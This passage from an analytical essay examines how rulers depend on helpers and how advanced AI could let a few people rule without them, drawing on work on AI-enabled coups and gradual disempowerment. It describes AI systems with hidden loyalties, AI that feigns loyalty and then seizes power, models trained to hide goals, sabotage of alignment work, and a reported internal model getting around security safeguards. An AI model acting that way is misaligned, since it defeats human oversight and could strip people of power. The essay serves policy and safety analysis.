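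Amodei thinks competition can push companies towards caution as well as recklessness. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies usually become interested in the practices because they want the same recruits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also thinks the company has a mixed record of making sacrifices for safety. If Amodei is even partly right, though, the scarcity of employees gives a careful company some leverage over its rivals, at least while they need people.

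### A letter from the staff

On July 28, four months before the delay, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to the statement, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It had 1,171 signatures at an early count and 1,324 at a later one that Willison cites.

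The 2026 open letter is more like the Staffordshire pottery owners' request for a law on children's hours than the 2023 letter that brought Altman back, in which more than nine in ten OpenAI employees threatened to leave. In 2026, 350 of OpenAI's roughly 10,500 employees signed, or 3.3%, by a count that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The figures were 9.8% at Anthropic and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. The signers didn't threaten to stop working, and they weren't defying their bosses. Amodei signed, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. We therefore can't infer from the letter how many employees would refuse an order that their chief executive really wanted them to carry out.

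Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as one in which everyone might be safer going slowly but whoever slows alone loses. That is a harder problem than the one Weingast's citizens face. Suppose two companies each value the possible outcomes like this:

| | The other company slows | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
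| **This company slows** | 3 | 0 |
| **This company races** | 4 | 2 |

Racing is better for each company whatever the other does, so even a firm promise to slow down wouldn't help, and only an enforceable rule would. But suppose each company fears an accident enough to value racing alone at 2.5 instead of 4. Then slowing is better as long as the other company slows too, so each only needs to be confident that the other will.

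John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Such common knowledge would help a lot in the second situation and very little in the first. Amodei's delay suggests that at least one chief executive doesn't see the choice entirely as it appears in the table. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards. But both delays were short, and a company willing to delay training for six weeks might not be willing to delay it for a year.

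### How the cases differ

| Who acted | Formal authority | Who could get in the way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon | Declare martial law | Legislators, soldiers and police | Over in six hours |
| Truss | Pass a budget with a large majority | Lenders, then her own party | Most of it gone in under four weeks |
| Khodorkovsky | Run or sell his company | A president with the courts behind him | Lost the company and ten years |
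| Zuckerberg | Outvote all other shareholders | Staff and Apple, but hardly investors | Kept spending for years |
| OpenAI's board | Dismiss the chief executive | Staff with an offer from Microsoft | Reversed in five days |
| Anthropic on military use | Set terms for its models | A customer that also makes the rules | One designation upheld, one struck down |
| Anthropic on training | Postpone its own model | Investors and rivals | Delay went ahead, with little effect on the field |

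Dependence on other people clearly limited Yoon, Truss and OpenAI's board. Each gave an order or made a decision that they formally had the power to make, and each lost within weeks because other people withdrew their support. Those people had little in common except that they could withdraw without losing much. Soldiers could carry out orders slowly, investors could sell, and OpenAI's staff could take jobs elsewhere.

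Zuckerberg is the clearest case of control despite dependence, since investors who sold their shares took no money out of Meta. Amodei's delay also shows control over Anthropic's training schedule. But he had very little control over the pace of AI, and his call for legislation suggests that he knows it.

In the Yukos affair, the Kremlin went from depending on rich owners to depending on officials it had appointed. Altman came to depend on grateful employees and a powerful investor instead of a suspicious board. The Pentagon replaced a supplier that set conditions with suppliers it found easier to deal with, and it still can't build the AI models itself. None of these changes made anyone self-sufficient, but they did change how likely the next refusal was, which is most of what matters to the person giving orders.

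### Why six cases can't say how often

These cases are famous because something dramatic happened, and people who lose a fight over control tend to be more newsworthy than those who quietly win one. Suppose 1,000 chief executives overrule their investors, and 950 keep their jobs while 50 are dismissed. If half of the dismissals become well known but only 1% of the successes do, there will be 25 famous failures and 9 or 10 famous successes. Someone who studied only the famous cases would conclude that investors win more than 70% of the time, when they win 5% of the time.

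Picking the six cases at random would remove that bias, but the sample would still be small. If three of the six leaders turned out to be limited by the people they depended on, the true share could easily be anywhere between 12% and 88%. Random selection would also require a list to draw from, and no sensible list contains both a president who sends troops into a parliament and a founder who overspends on headsets, even though both have tested their control.

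A single case can still refute a claim that something always or never happens. Meta shows that investors don't always dictate what a public company does, and one weekend at OpenAI shows that individually replaceable employees can sometimes overrule the people who employ them.

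## The argument that AI would let a few people rule without helpers

OpenAI's board gave way in 2023 because the company needed the staff who were threatening to leave. If AI systems could have done their work, the directors could have let them go to Microsoft. Some researchers think rulers, generals and company owners may soon be able to replace the people they depend on with AI, which would remove one of the main limits on what a few people can do to everyone else.

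These researchers accept that rulers depend on the people who obey them and that this limits what rulers can do, but they don't think the dependence will last. In Emerson's terms, AI could become an alternative source of almost every kind of help at once. Arendt had already made this point about soldiers when she made an exception for robot armies. The newer argument also covers officials, engineers and taxpayers.

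So the more someone agrees with La Boétie, the more they should worry about machines replacing soldiers and clerks. Someone who thinks soldiers and clerks hardly ever refuse an order has less reason to worry.

### From loyal people to loyal machines

The fullest version of the argument is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. They define an AI-enabled coup as a seizure of power by one person or a small group using advanced AI in place of human helpers. They assume AI that is better than top human experts at strategy, weapons development, hacking and public administration, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. They acknowledge that the systems of early 2025 were far less capable than this.

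The argument starts from the premise that even dictators need other people to fight, administer and produce. Established democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to the country's institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. This check has often failed elsewhere. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions, because the rest of the army stayed out.

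The next step in the argument is that a leader could replace these people with AI systems that obey him alone. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, since legislators and generals will want military AI to follow the law. But it could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army facing a hostile rival buys robots in a hurry. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. It is hard to argue with a president about exceptions, because he has a good reason to want the army to carry out orders.

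An AI system might also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the ministry that uses it while serving someone else, most likely a senior person at the company that built it. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. In 2025, building a hidden loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing would have been very hard, because it takes a lot of technical work. If AI systems did that work, there might be no human witnesses, and each generation of systems could pass the loyalty on to the next. This is the most speculative step in the argument. Detection methods will also improve, and nobody knows whether they will improve faster than methods of hiding loyalties.

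Finally, a few people might have much better AI than everyone else. Training costs are rising, governments may merge projects for security reasons, and a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull ahead. Within a company, managers will probably restrict the most dangerous abilities to a few staff, and a chief executive could insist on being one of them. Once AI does most of the research, fewer employees will have reason to use the newest system, so fewer will know what it can do.

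The new ruler could later replace even his accomplices, which ought to make them hesitate. Selectorate theory implies that a general who helps a president take power with machines removes the president's only reason to keep paying him.

Some of the paper's scenarios do not replace any soldiers. In one, most officers consult the same AI adviser, and a small group gets it to tell those officers that a coup already has broad support. Each officer could still refuse to go along, but he would expect to be the only one. Kavka's tyrant stays in power through the same kind of expectation, but he usually has to wait for it to form by itself.

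Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, are unsure whether AI would make coups easier on balance. Fewer people would have to go along with an AI army's actions, but its designers could write limits into the software on who may order what, and these would be harder to ignore than a custom among officers.

### How many people have to say yes

Some simple arithmetic shows why the number of helpers matters. If a plan needs n people, and each complies with probability 0.95 regardless of what the others do, the chance that all of them comply is

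P(all comply) = 0.95ⁿ

This is the first column of figures in the table below. Even though each helper is very likely to obey, the plan will almost certainly fail if it needs 100 of them, but will probably work if it needs only three.

| Helpers needed | Independent decisions | Shared mood | Copies of one AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 86% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 67% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 50% | 95% |

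People in a coup do not decide independently, though. In the "shared mood" column, the plotters look certain to win half the time and everybody complies, while the other half of the time each person complies with probability 0.9. The average helper is as obedient as before, but the chance of getting all 100 rises from 0.6% to 50%. If fear spreads among helpers, needing many of them is therefore a much weaker safeguard than the formula suggests. This spread of fear may also help explain how more than 200 coups succeeded.

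One person's refusal can also lead others to refuse. A plan that needs everyone fails at the first refusal anyway, but most plans can spare a few people, and for those the spread matters. Suppose a plan needs any 90 of 100 people to comply. If they decide independently, it succeeds about 99% of the time. If instead a refusal by any of the first ten becomes known and makes everyone else only 80% likely to comply, the chance of success drops to about 60%. Most of Milgram's participants who watched two others stop also stopped, which suggests that something like this can happen.

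Copies of one AI model have had the same training, so they will tend to respond to the same order in the same way. The last column shows the extreme case, in which a million copies are as likely to obey as one. In that case the copies would also refuse together, so if developers train a model to obey an unlawful order only 5% of the time, a leader with a million copies has a 95% chance of getting no help at all. Identical machines wouldn't have the coordination problem that human soldiers have, so a well-trained AI army could in principle be a better safeguard than a human one.

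Whether an AI system refuses an unlawful order depends almost entirely on how a few people train it, and a leader can ask more than once. If each new wording of the order had an independent 5% chance of working, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded. A soldier would remember receiving an unlawful order and might call a journalist, but an AI system may keep no memory of earlier requests. This is one reason Forethought wants AI companies to log how people use their models and have someone review the logs.

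It also recommends that armies buy AI from several companies. If an unlawful plan needs three different systems and each has a 30% chance of obeying, the chance that all three obey is only 2.7%, assuming again that their responses are independent. If the three companies trained their models in much the same way, the chance that all three obey could be close to 30%.

Some of the 2026 writing on power concentration goes further and borrows a tactic from dictators, who have long protected themselves by having rival forces watch each other. A democracy could have AI systems with different allegiances do the same, and require several officials to approve any drastic action. But rival forces tend to cooperate badly in a war, so generals may well resist this.

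### When a state no longer needs its taxpayers

Ordinary people could also lose power without any coup. Drago and Laine argue that states and companies invest in people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because they can threaten those in charge, through votes or revolt. AI that replaces most labour would remove the first reason and might weaken the second. A government could then fund itself with taxes from AI companies and a few other large firms, and would gain nothing financially from its citizens' health or education. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse.

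A government's financial reason to educate people can disappear long before work does. Suppose a year of schooling costs the government $10,000 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by $60,000, of which the government collects 30% in tax. It gets back $18,000, so even a selfish government would pay for the school. If AI halves the value of what the pupil learned, the government gets back only $9,000. The schooling still raises the pupil's earnings by $30,000, three times what it cost, but the government loses $1,000 on it.

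Drago and Laine think the problem is who would have a reason to fund schools. Some people reply that parents will always want human teachers, but in their view this doesn't address the funding problem.

They make a similar argument about owners. Talent is surprisingly hard to buy, because rich people struggle to recognise it, it is scarce, and the most talented people often care more about their work than about pay. These limits would not apply to a talented AI system, which a company could copy as often as it liked. That would remove much of scarce employees' leverage, including that of the recruits who, according to Amodei, push AI companies to compete on safety.

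The careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Its *Extreme power concentration* points out that anyone who wants to do something on that scale today has to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable. 80,000 Hours also expects the routes to concentrated power to reinforce one another. Wealth buys political influence, and control over what people read makes it harder for them to notice what is happening and to organise. Elections might continue but matter less, because AI could change the world faster than voters could react.

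The selectorate calculation assumed that a ruler's revenue stays the same however badly he treats everyone outside his coalition. That assumption would be much more realistic for a ruler who taxed data centres than for one who taxes people.

### Evidence from oil-funded states

Some governments already get much of their revenue without taxing many people. According to Drago and Laine, oil provides about 75% of government revenue in Saudi Arabia and about 30% in Norway. Taxes on all companies provided only 11.5% in the average rich country in 2022, so most governments are still far from relying on AI companies for most of their revenue.

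In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, the political scientist Michael Ross (2015) reviewed the large literature on how oil affects politics and found strong evidence that it helps authoritarian governments survive. Between 1960 and 1979, autocracies with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies. After 1979, those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so as those with it. Ross attributes the change to most oil-rich developing countries nationalising their oil industries in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had taken much of the profit. So it matters who collects the money, and AI would presumably affect governments in this way only if they managed to tax it.

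The usual explanation is that a ruler with oil can keep taxes low and spending high, so people have less to complain about. Taxation also seems to affect how closely people watch their officials. Ross describes a field experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers in which those in a "taxation" treatment monitored officials more, while those in a "windfall" treatment did not.

If oil protects autocrats, they should become weaker when it runs out. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. Many other countries also became more democratic in those decades, so it is more informative to compare the 36 with the general trend among oil producers. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy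 scores had risen by about 9 points out of 100 relative to that trend. Government revenue fell soon after the peak and pro-democracy protests increased, as the theory predicts. The scores had been flat before the peak, which makes it less likely that something else happening around the same time in many of these countries caused the rise.

Other researchers doubt that there is a resource curse. Haber and Menaldo (2007), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with itself over time and found that dependence on resources did not make authoritarian rule last longer. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The big oil change* that this might be true before the 1970s but not since about 1980. Ross, who is a party to the dispute, says that adding a marker for the later period to Haber and Menaldo's models overturned their result.

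In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner make a different objection. They find that Latin American oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic. They think any resource curse is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, some of which are tiny states that might distort the averages simply because they survived. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, the curse disappears, and oil may even have helped new democracies last in some regions.

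Oil has probably helped some autocrats stay in power since about 1980. There is much less evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies, the more relevant worry for the countries that lead in AI. Ross calls the findings on that question mixed, and some studies he reviews suggest that oil makes rich democracies with strong institutions more stable.

Norway is the usual example of a country that has avoided the problem. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. In the comments on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, one reader argued that every rich democracy that later gained wealth from natural resources had stayed democratic, but conceded that Norway was the only case. Norway is also a mild test, since about 70% of its government's revenue still comes from sources other than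 petroleum.

Comparing Oman with Equatorial Guinea is more revealing. Between 1995 and 2014 both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

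Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute the difference to what the rulers feared. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers faced an organised mass movement that wanted to overthrow them, and they spent oil money on public services to reduce its support. Worldwide, Eibl and Hertog found that oil-rich countries facing such a movement had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years than oil-rich countries without one. They argue that brief riots and separatist revolts are not enough to prompt such spending, because a ruler can wait out a riot and usually treats separatists as a military problem.

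A government that doesn't need its people's labour may still look after them if it fears them. Oil has replaced taxpayers, but every oil state still relies on human soldiers and police, who might change sides in a revolt. Oil money did not save the Shah of Iran in 1979. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and armed drones to make revolts much less threatening. If they are right, oil states are too hopeful a comparison, because oil frees rulers only from depending on taxpayers, while AI might also free them from fearing revolt.

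### Rivals, repairs, courts and time

One common objection is that rivals will have AI too. Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater with a single leading project, and that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had equally good systems. The two sides disagree about how large the gaps between projects will be. A six-month lead gives a company about 1.4 times its rival's capacity if the useful work its AI can do doubles every year, and 64 times if it doubles every month.

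Rivals are also less help against a president, who already commands the army, than against a company. Even rivals with resources may be unwilling to use them. The other Russian tycoons had plenty of money and lawyers when Putin took Yukos, but they stayed quiet.

The objection is stronger against the idea that one country might outgrow the rest of the world. 80,000 Hours notes that no country produces more than a quarter of the world's output. To reach 99%, a country that started with a quarter would have to grow about 300-fold relative to everyone else. That takes around 60 years if it grows 10% a year faster than the others, and about eight if its relative size doubles every year. Other countries are unlikely to do nothing for even eight years.

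It does little to answer the intelligence curse, because Drago and Laine expect several competing AI powers and fairly gradual progress. They fear that competition would make things worse, since a country that taxed its AI companies to support people who produced nothing could fall behind one that didn't.

Someone also has to make the chips, run the power stations and repair the robots. During a partial transition, the remaining workers might gain leverage because they would be hard to replace. But a ruler can watch ten people more easily than ten thousand, and can afford to pay each of them far more. They would also have less reason than soldiers to refuse, as Berkowitz said of the people who maintain drones. Eventually robots might do the repairs. Forethought cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour in 2025 and could cost less than $1 with mass production,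 though matching people at every task would still take big technical advances.

Foreign suppliers could refuse to sell a dictator new chips, but the chips he already had would keep working. An embargo might therefore take years to hurt him, which is too slow to stop a coup that takes hours or days.

South Korea's courts and legislature stopped President Yoon after he declared martial law in 2024, but they depended on people obeying them, or at least being slow to carry out his orders. Robots that put the president's orders first would have gone to the National Assembly without delay. If they put the constitution first instead, they would have had to decide within minutes whether martial law was valid, which took the Constitutional Court four months. A narrower rule, such as never keeping legislators out of their own building, would have been enough that night and is much easier to write down,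 but it is harder to think of all such rules in advance.

Foreign governments might intervene, though they have seldom brought down dictators. Sanctions would also do less damage to a ruler who relied on AI workers, since they do not need food.

A would-be dictator might also worry that his AI would turn on him, and 80,000 Hours thinks this fear could deter some people from trying. But it would only deter those who noticed the danger. Forethought describes a possible coup that succeeds with the help of AI that pretends to be loyal and then takes power for itself.

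I would give most weight to the objection that automation may happen slowly enough for laws to catch up.

 

Drago and Laine say regulation, unions, sceptical managers and high costs could all delay automation, and they expect robots to lag well behind office software. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every human task by 2047, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap mostly reflects the researchers' uncertainty, and AI has improved a great deal since they answered. Delay would at least give voters, unions and most of today's powerful people time to act, and nearly all of them stand to lose if a handful of others take control.

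However, slow automation provides less protection than it seems to. A coup may need only a few automated battalions, and a government can lose its financial reason to fund schools while most people still have jobs. Gradual change also gives people no obvious moment to resist. In Weingast's model, citizens need to agree in advance on which act they will all resist, and it is hard to see which deployment of police robots or cut in school funding that would be. The dictator's allies in Svolik's model face the same difficulty, since they lose their power one ministry at a time.

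## The dispute over whether those at the top would lose control too

A dictator who replaces his soldiers and officials with AI no longer has to worry about them, but he then depends on the AI. Some researchers think he would eventually lose control too, even if no machine rebelled against him. In their view, AI would first free the people at the top from needing everyone else, and then make the people at the top unnecessary as well.

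Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe this as a loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces people in them, without a sudden takeover. They argue that these institutions have served people because people control them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because people do all the work in them. Tax clerks have relatives who pay tax, and soldiers come from towns the army may one day have to occupy. Like Drago and Laine, they think a government that needs its people's work has a reason to look after them.

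Being needed by a government gives people only rough protection from it. The Khmer Rouge depended entirely on Cambodian farm labour, yet their rule killed about a fifth of the population in under four years. But few governments have killed on that scale, and people whose work a government needs can usually get something in return.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to remove this protection. Suppose the chief executive who closed the factory starts using AI to plan production. She changes a third of its plans in the first year but only one in a hundred by the fifth, because her changes usually lose money and the board has noticed. She still signs every plan and could refuse to, so she has some control. But she has very little discretion, since the board would soon replace her if she kept overruling the AI. The factory owners Marx described were under similar pressure, though they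 still had to hire people.

The same thing could happen to ministers, editors and generals, and each loss could speed up the others. Companies that profit from replacing staff can spend some of the profit lobbying for laws that make replacement easier. Voters who earn nothing have less to withhold from a government that ignores them. If AI writes most of what people read, it may also persuade them that handing over decisions is sensible. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to slow the process but think nobody has a plausible plan for stopping it. They also don't think it would be enough to make each AI system do what its designers intend.

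### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson, who worked on Forethought's research into AI-enabled coups, responded to the argument in rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that most people could lose their influence this way, but doubts that everyone would unless the AI is misaligned with the people in charge of it.

People would stop earning wages, he argues, but some of them would still own the companies, land and data centres. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to these owners. If AI systems earn wages, competition should push those wages down to little more than the cost of running the systems, because they are easy to copy, and governments could tax whatever was left. AI could also invest on the owners' behalf, so they wouldn't need any business skill. A very small group of humans would therefore hold the wealth.

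Davidson makes a similar point about culture. AI may produce most films, articles and songs, but people with money will still choose among them. People who fall for manipulative AI will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who do well.

Davidson's main argument concerns the state. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and he thinks dozens of people control them. If these people have solved alignment, each of them can have a truthful assistant that is smarter than any human and would warn them if they were about to lose everything. They are few enough to reach an agreement, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cheating less attractive. Davidson finds it hard to see concretely how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would end up powerless. At worst, he suggests, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems compete, then come out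 and decide what to do with the winnings.

He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Someone who gave extreme power concentration a 10% chance would therefore give this outcome about 1%, which is still high for something that might be permanent. One of the paper's authors replied that a risk doesn't have to be as likely as the others to deserve attention.

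Davidson also thinks most of the work on gradual loss of control can wait. A coup might be over before anyone could respond, but a gradual loss would give people years to study the problem, with AI to help them. He doesn't assume that handing decisions to AI would be bad, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and refusing to let a truly aligned AI decide could be a serious mistake.

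The two sides agree on a good deal. They disagree mainly about whom the AI systems would obey, how much it would cost to keep people in charge, and whether a few leaders could stick to an agreement.

### Whom the AI obeys

Davidson imagines AI loyal to particular leaders. In the comments on Davidson's notes, Kulveit replied that the AI in a ministry or a large company would more likely be loyal to the institution. He thinks it is a mistake to picture states and corporations as controlled by a few dozen people, because the person nominally in charge is often "more a servant of the entity".

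Another contribution to the debate applies this to chief executives and prime ministers. They get money, status and some power in return for making the decisions that keep the company growing or the state strong. Most don't experience this as a bargain, because they believe in the decisions.

Evidence from sudden deaths supports this view better for chief executives than for autocrats, because economic growth sometimes changed sharply after an autocrat died. Mark Zuckerberg doesn't fit this view at all, since he kept spending on virtual reality against his investors' wishes.

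Kulveit then poses a dilemma. If the American government's AI systems are loyal to the government as a whole, officials will end up approving whatever the systems propose, and no human will have much power over the state. If the systems are loyal to the president, the country becomes a personal dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist.

Davidson asked why the people in office would let the first of these happen, since they could see it coming and change the AI's goals. Also, if the AI is loyal to the state, it should pursue the state's official aims, which include protecting its people.

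One answer is that officials may deliberately give up the ability to change the AI's goals. To prevent coups, Forethought wants military AI to follow the law even when the head of state orders otherwise. This is sensible, but it also means that no single person can redirect the army. Independent central banks have worked on a similar principle for decades. A finance minister can't lower interest rates, but parliament can change the law under which the bank operates. People keep control in this arrangement as long as the legislature can still amend the rules and understands them well enough to know when it should. So there is at least one option between Kulveit's two, though it requires legislators to do more than approve what the AI drafts.

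Another proposal is to give everyone a personal AI representative. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks this would help only a little, because states and corporations pursue goals too. He asks readers to imagine that individuals account for 60% of the agency in the world, corporations for 20% and states for 20%, and stresses that the numbers are only illustrative. If AI makes all three equally more capable, those shares stay the same. But suppose it doubles what individuals can do and multiplies what corporations and states can do by ten, because they can afford far more computing power. Then individuals' share is

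(60 × 2) / (60 × 2 + 20 × 10 + 20 × 10) = 23%

In this example, individuals lose more than half of their share even though everyone has a loyal and capable assistant. Whether that amounts to human disempowerment depends on who directs the corporations and states. If a few owners and officials direct them, as Davidson believes, the example describes power concentration.

### How British kings lost their power

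Kulveit's best-known example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from bodies that collected customs for the king in about the thirteenth century, when he had a large say in what people paid and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't set the rates or decide how the money is spent. Human owners might likewise nominally receive income from an economy they no longer direct.

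David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, made a similar comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening around them, but they mostly missed out on the enormous new source of wealth. Duvenaud also asked how kings who had once owned everything became figureheads with very little freedom to act.

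One reader of Davidson's notes objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed in 1649. His son regained the throne but had to accept more limits, and James II lost it again in 1688 after defying Parliament. Louis XVI of France was overthrown in a revolution and guillotined. Later British kings gave up their remaining power because they knew what could happen if they refused. On this reading, the equivalent would be AI systems seizing some countries by force while the rest surrendered, which is much closer to the usual story of an AI takeover.

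The objection is right about the decisive contests, but the king also lost a good deal of his power in peacetime. No monarch has refused assent to a bill since Queen Anne in 1708. In 1760, decades before the French Revolution, George III handed Parliament the income from the Crown's lands in exchange for a fixed allowance. No one was threatening him with force at the time, though fear of another civil war may have made such concessions easier.

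The example also fits because a title can last for centuries after losing its power. But the king's power went to ministers and members of parliament, who wanted it, organised to get it and knew how to use it. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues requires an outcome with no precedent in British history, in which no person gains the power that leaders lose.

Culture may have weakened kings as well. Most of the best writers in eighteenth-century France were not great aristocrats, so the court read people like Voltaire, and some aristocrats sincerely came to believe that they had too much power. AI that writes most of what people read might persuade them to give up power in the same way. But the reader who raised this possibility also argued that the French court put up with Voltaire because no royalist was half as witty, whereas AI would let even a small group produce endless entertaining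 arguments for keeping humans in charge. If people preferred those arguments, the small group would win.

Kulveit doubts that people's preferences would protect them, because culture forms those preferences. He points out that people in India and Pakistan make their living from posts on anonymous accounts that influence what Elon Musk thinks, though Musk is more than ten million times richer than they are. Davidson replies that humans would own the AI systems that write such posts, and that ideas that harmed Musk would tend to reduce his influence. Neither reply is reassuring about what people would come to believe, because a company can make money from posts that mislead readers without anyone there wanting the overall result.

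In a comment under Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett wrote that gradual and peaceful human disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. He noted that aristocrats lost influence through economic growth, and that most people don't regret it. But the people who gained from the aristocracy's decline were other humans, and the aristocrats kept rights that their former tenants had an interest in upholding. Neither would necessarily be true if humans as a whole lost power.

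### The cost of keeping people in charge

One participant in the debate proposed a simple model of how competition could push people out of power. Two teams compete, each made up of people and AI systems. The people on team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The people on team B give the same instruction, but require that they stay in charge. Whichever team is more powerful at the end of the week survives. The participant expects team A to survive, with its people no longer in power.

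Suppose that keeping people in charge costs team B 1% of its relative size each week, perhaps because its AI has to wait for somebody to read and approve its plans. If the teams start out equal, then after n weeks

B's size / A's size = 0.99ⁿ

Team B is 59% of its rival's size after one year and 7% after five. This result depends heavily on how large the disadvantage is and whether it recurs.

| Cost to team B | Relative size after one year | Relative size after five years |
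|---|---|---|
| 0.02% every week | 99% | 95% |
| 0.1% every week | 95% | 77% |
| 1% every week | 59% | 7% |
| One month's growth, once | 94% | 94% |

The last row assumes that both teams double in size every year. A month's pause then leaves team B permanently 6% smaller.

A loss of 1% a week is large. If both teams could otherwise grow by 2% a week, doubling in about eight months, consulting people would halve team B's growth. Supporting people without consulting them would slow it far less. If team B spent 1% of its output on its people's needs instead of on growth, it would grow by 1.98% a week and fall behind its rival by only about 0.02% a week. In an economy that grows by 2% a year, as rich countries do now, a team that stopped growing entirely would take a year to fall 2% behind. The model is therefore much more worrying if AI speeds up growth enormously.

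Critics of the model think the disadvantage would be mostly one-time. If team B has AI it can trust, the AI doesn't need to wait for approvals. It can compete exactly as team A's does and let the people decide later how to use what it has won. Davidson adds that slightly misaligned AI probably wouldn't stay misaligned for long. Companies could have millions of AI researchers work on alignment, and each improvement would make those researchers more trustworthy. If they made no progress, they would most likely be sabotaging the work, which is the more familiar danger of AI that seeks power.

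One of the paper's authors answered that safety would keep getting in the way of performance. Developers might know how to make a system safe and still not do it, because a rival's less careful system earned more. Checking whether each new system is trustworthy may also be expensive, even if the system turns out to be fine.

A single delay can be disastrous if the winner takes everything. Suppose teams A and B are racing to build the first powerful AI, and team B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. If neither team pauses, team B wins half the time. If only team B pauses, spending a month on alignment, it wins only when it started more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. If that month's work succeeds half the time, team B's people end up in charge in only one case in six. The critic who made this calculation classes the other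 five cases as failures of alignment or of caution, not as gradual disempowerment, but the distinction makes little difference to the people on team B, who don't end up in charge either way.

A smaller team can survive, though it often loses a fight to the finish. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, modelled battles in which each side can aim at individual enemies, and found that fighting strength rises with the square of numbers. In his model, a force 59% as large as its equally well-armed enemy would lose every soldier, while the enemy would keep about 80% of its own. But countries seldom fight to the finish. North Korea has survived for decades next to a neighbour whose economy is dozens of times larger, with the help of artillery, nuclear weapons and China.

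A smaller company can survive as long as its customers pay enough to cover its costs. It gets into trouble when larger rivals can sell below those costs, or when its investors can move their money to a company that grows faster. A founder with most of the votes could ignore the investors for a while. Governments could also require both teams to keep people in charge, as Parliament applied one rule to all the Staffordshire potteries, but a team in a country without the rule would not be bound by it.

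### Whether a few leaders could hold back

Leaders who can see the danger still have to stop racing. In the earlier table of two AI companies, racing was always better, with 4 for racing alone, 3 each if both slow down and 2 each if both race. But suppose the companies face that choice every year, with probability d that there will be another round, and each promises to race forever once the other has cheated. Going slowly is then worthwhile if

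3 / (1 − d) ≥ 4 + 2d / (1 − d)

This holds whenever d is at least one half. Davidson's optimism is reasonable if leaders expect to keep dealing with each other for years. It is less reasonable if a year of secret racing might produce an irreversible lead, because there may then be no later rounds in which to punish the cheat.

The deal is also harder to sustain when cheating is hard to spot. If a company can race for two years before the other finds out, d has to be at least 0.71. AI might be good at inspecting other AI systems, but Davidson noticed a problem when he tried to make the best case for the other side. Before a country lets a foreign AI examine its training data and code, it needs to know that the AI won't pass on secrets, and to find that out it would have to inspect the foreign AI first.

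In that version there are about 20 leading companies and several rival blocs, so hundreds of people would have to agree, and some might hate each other too much to accept even a good deal. People also adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, such as that what happens in twenty years doesn't matter or that AI deserves to inherit the world. Companies stop offering AI that is truthful about awkward subjects because it makes them look bad, and eventually their own staff lose access to it. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought changes this large were unlikely.

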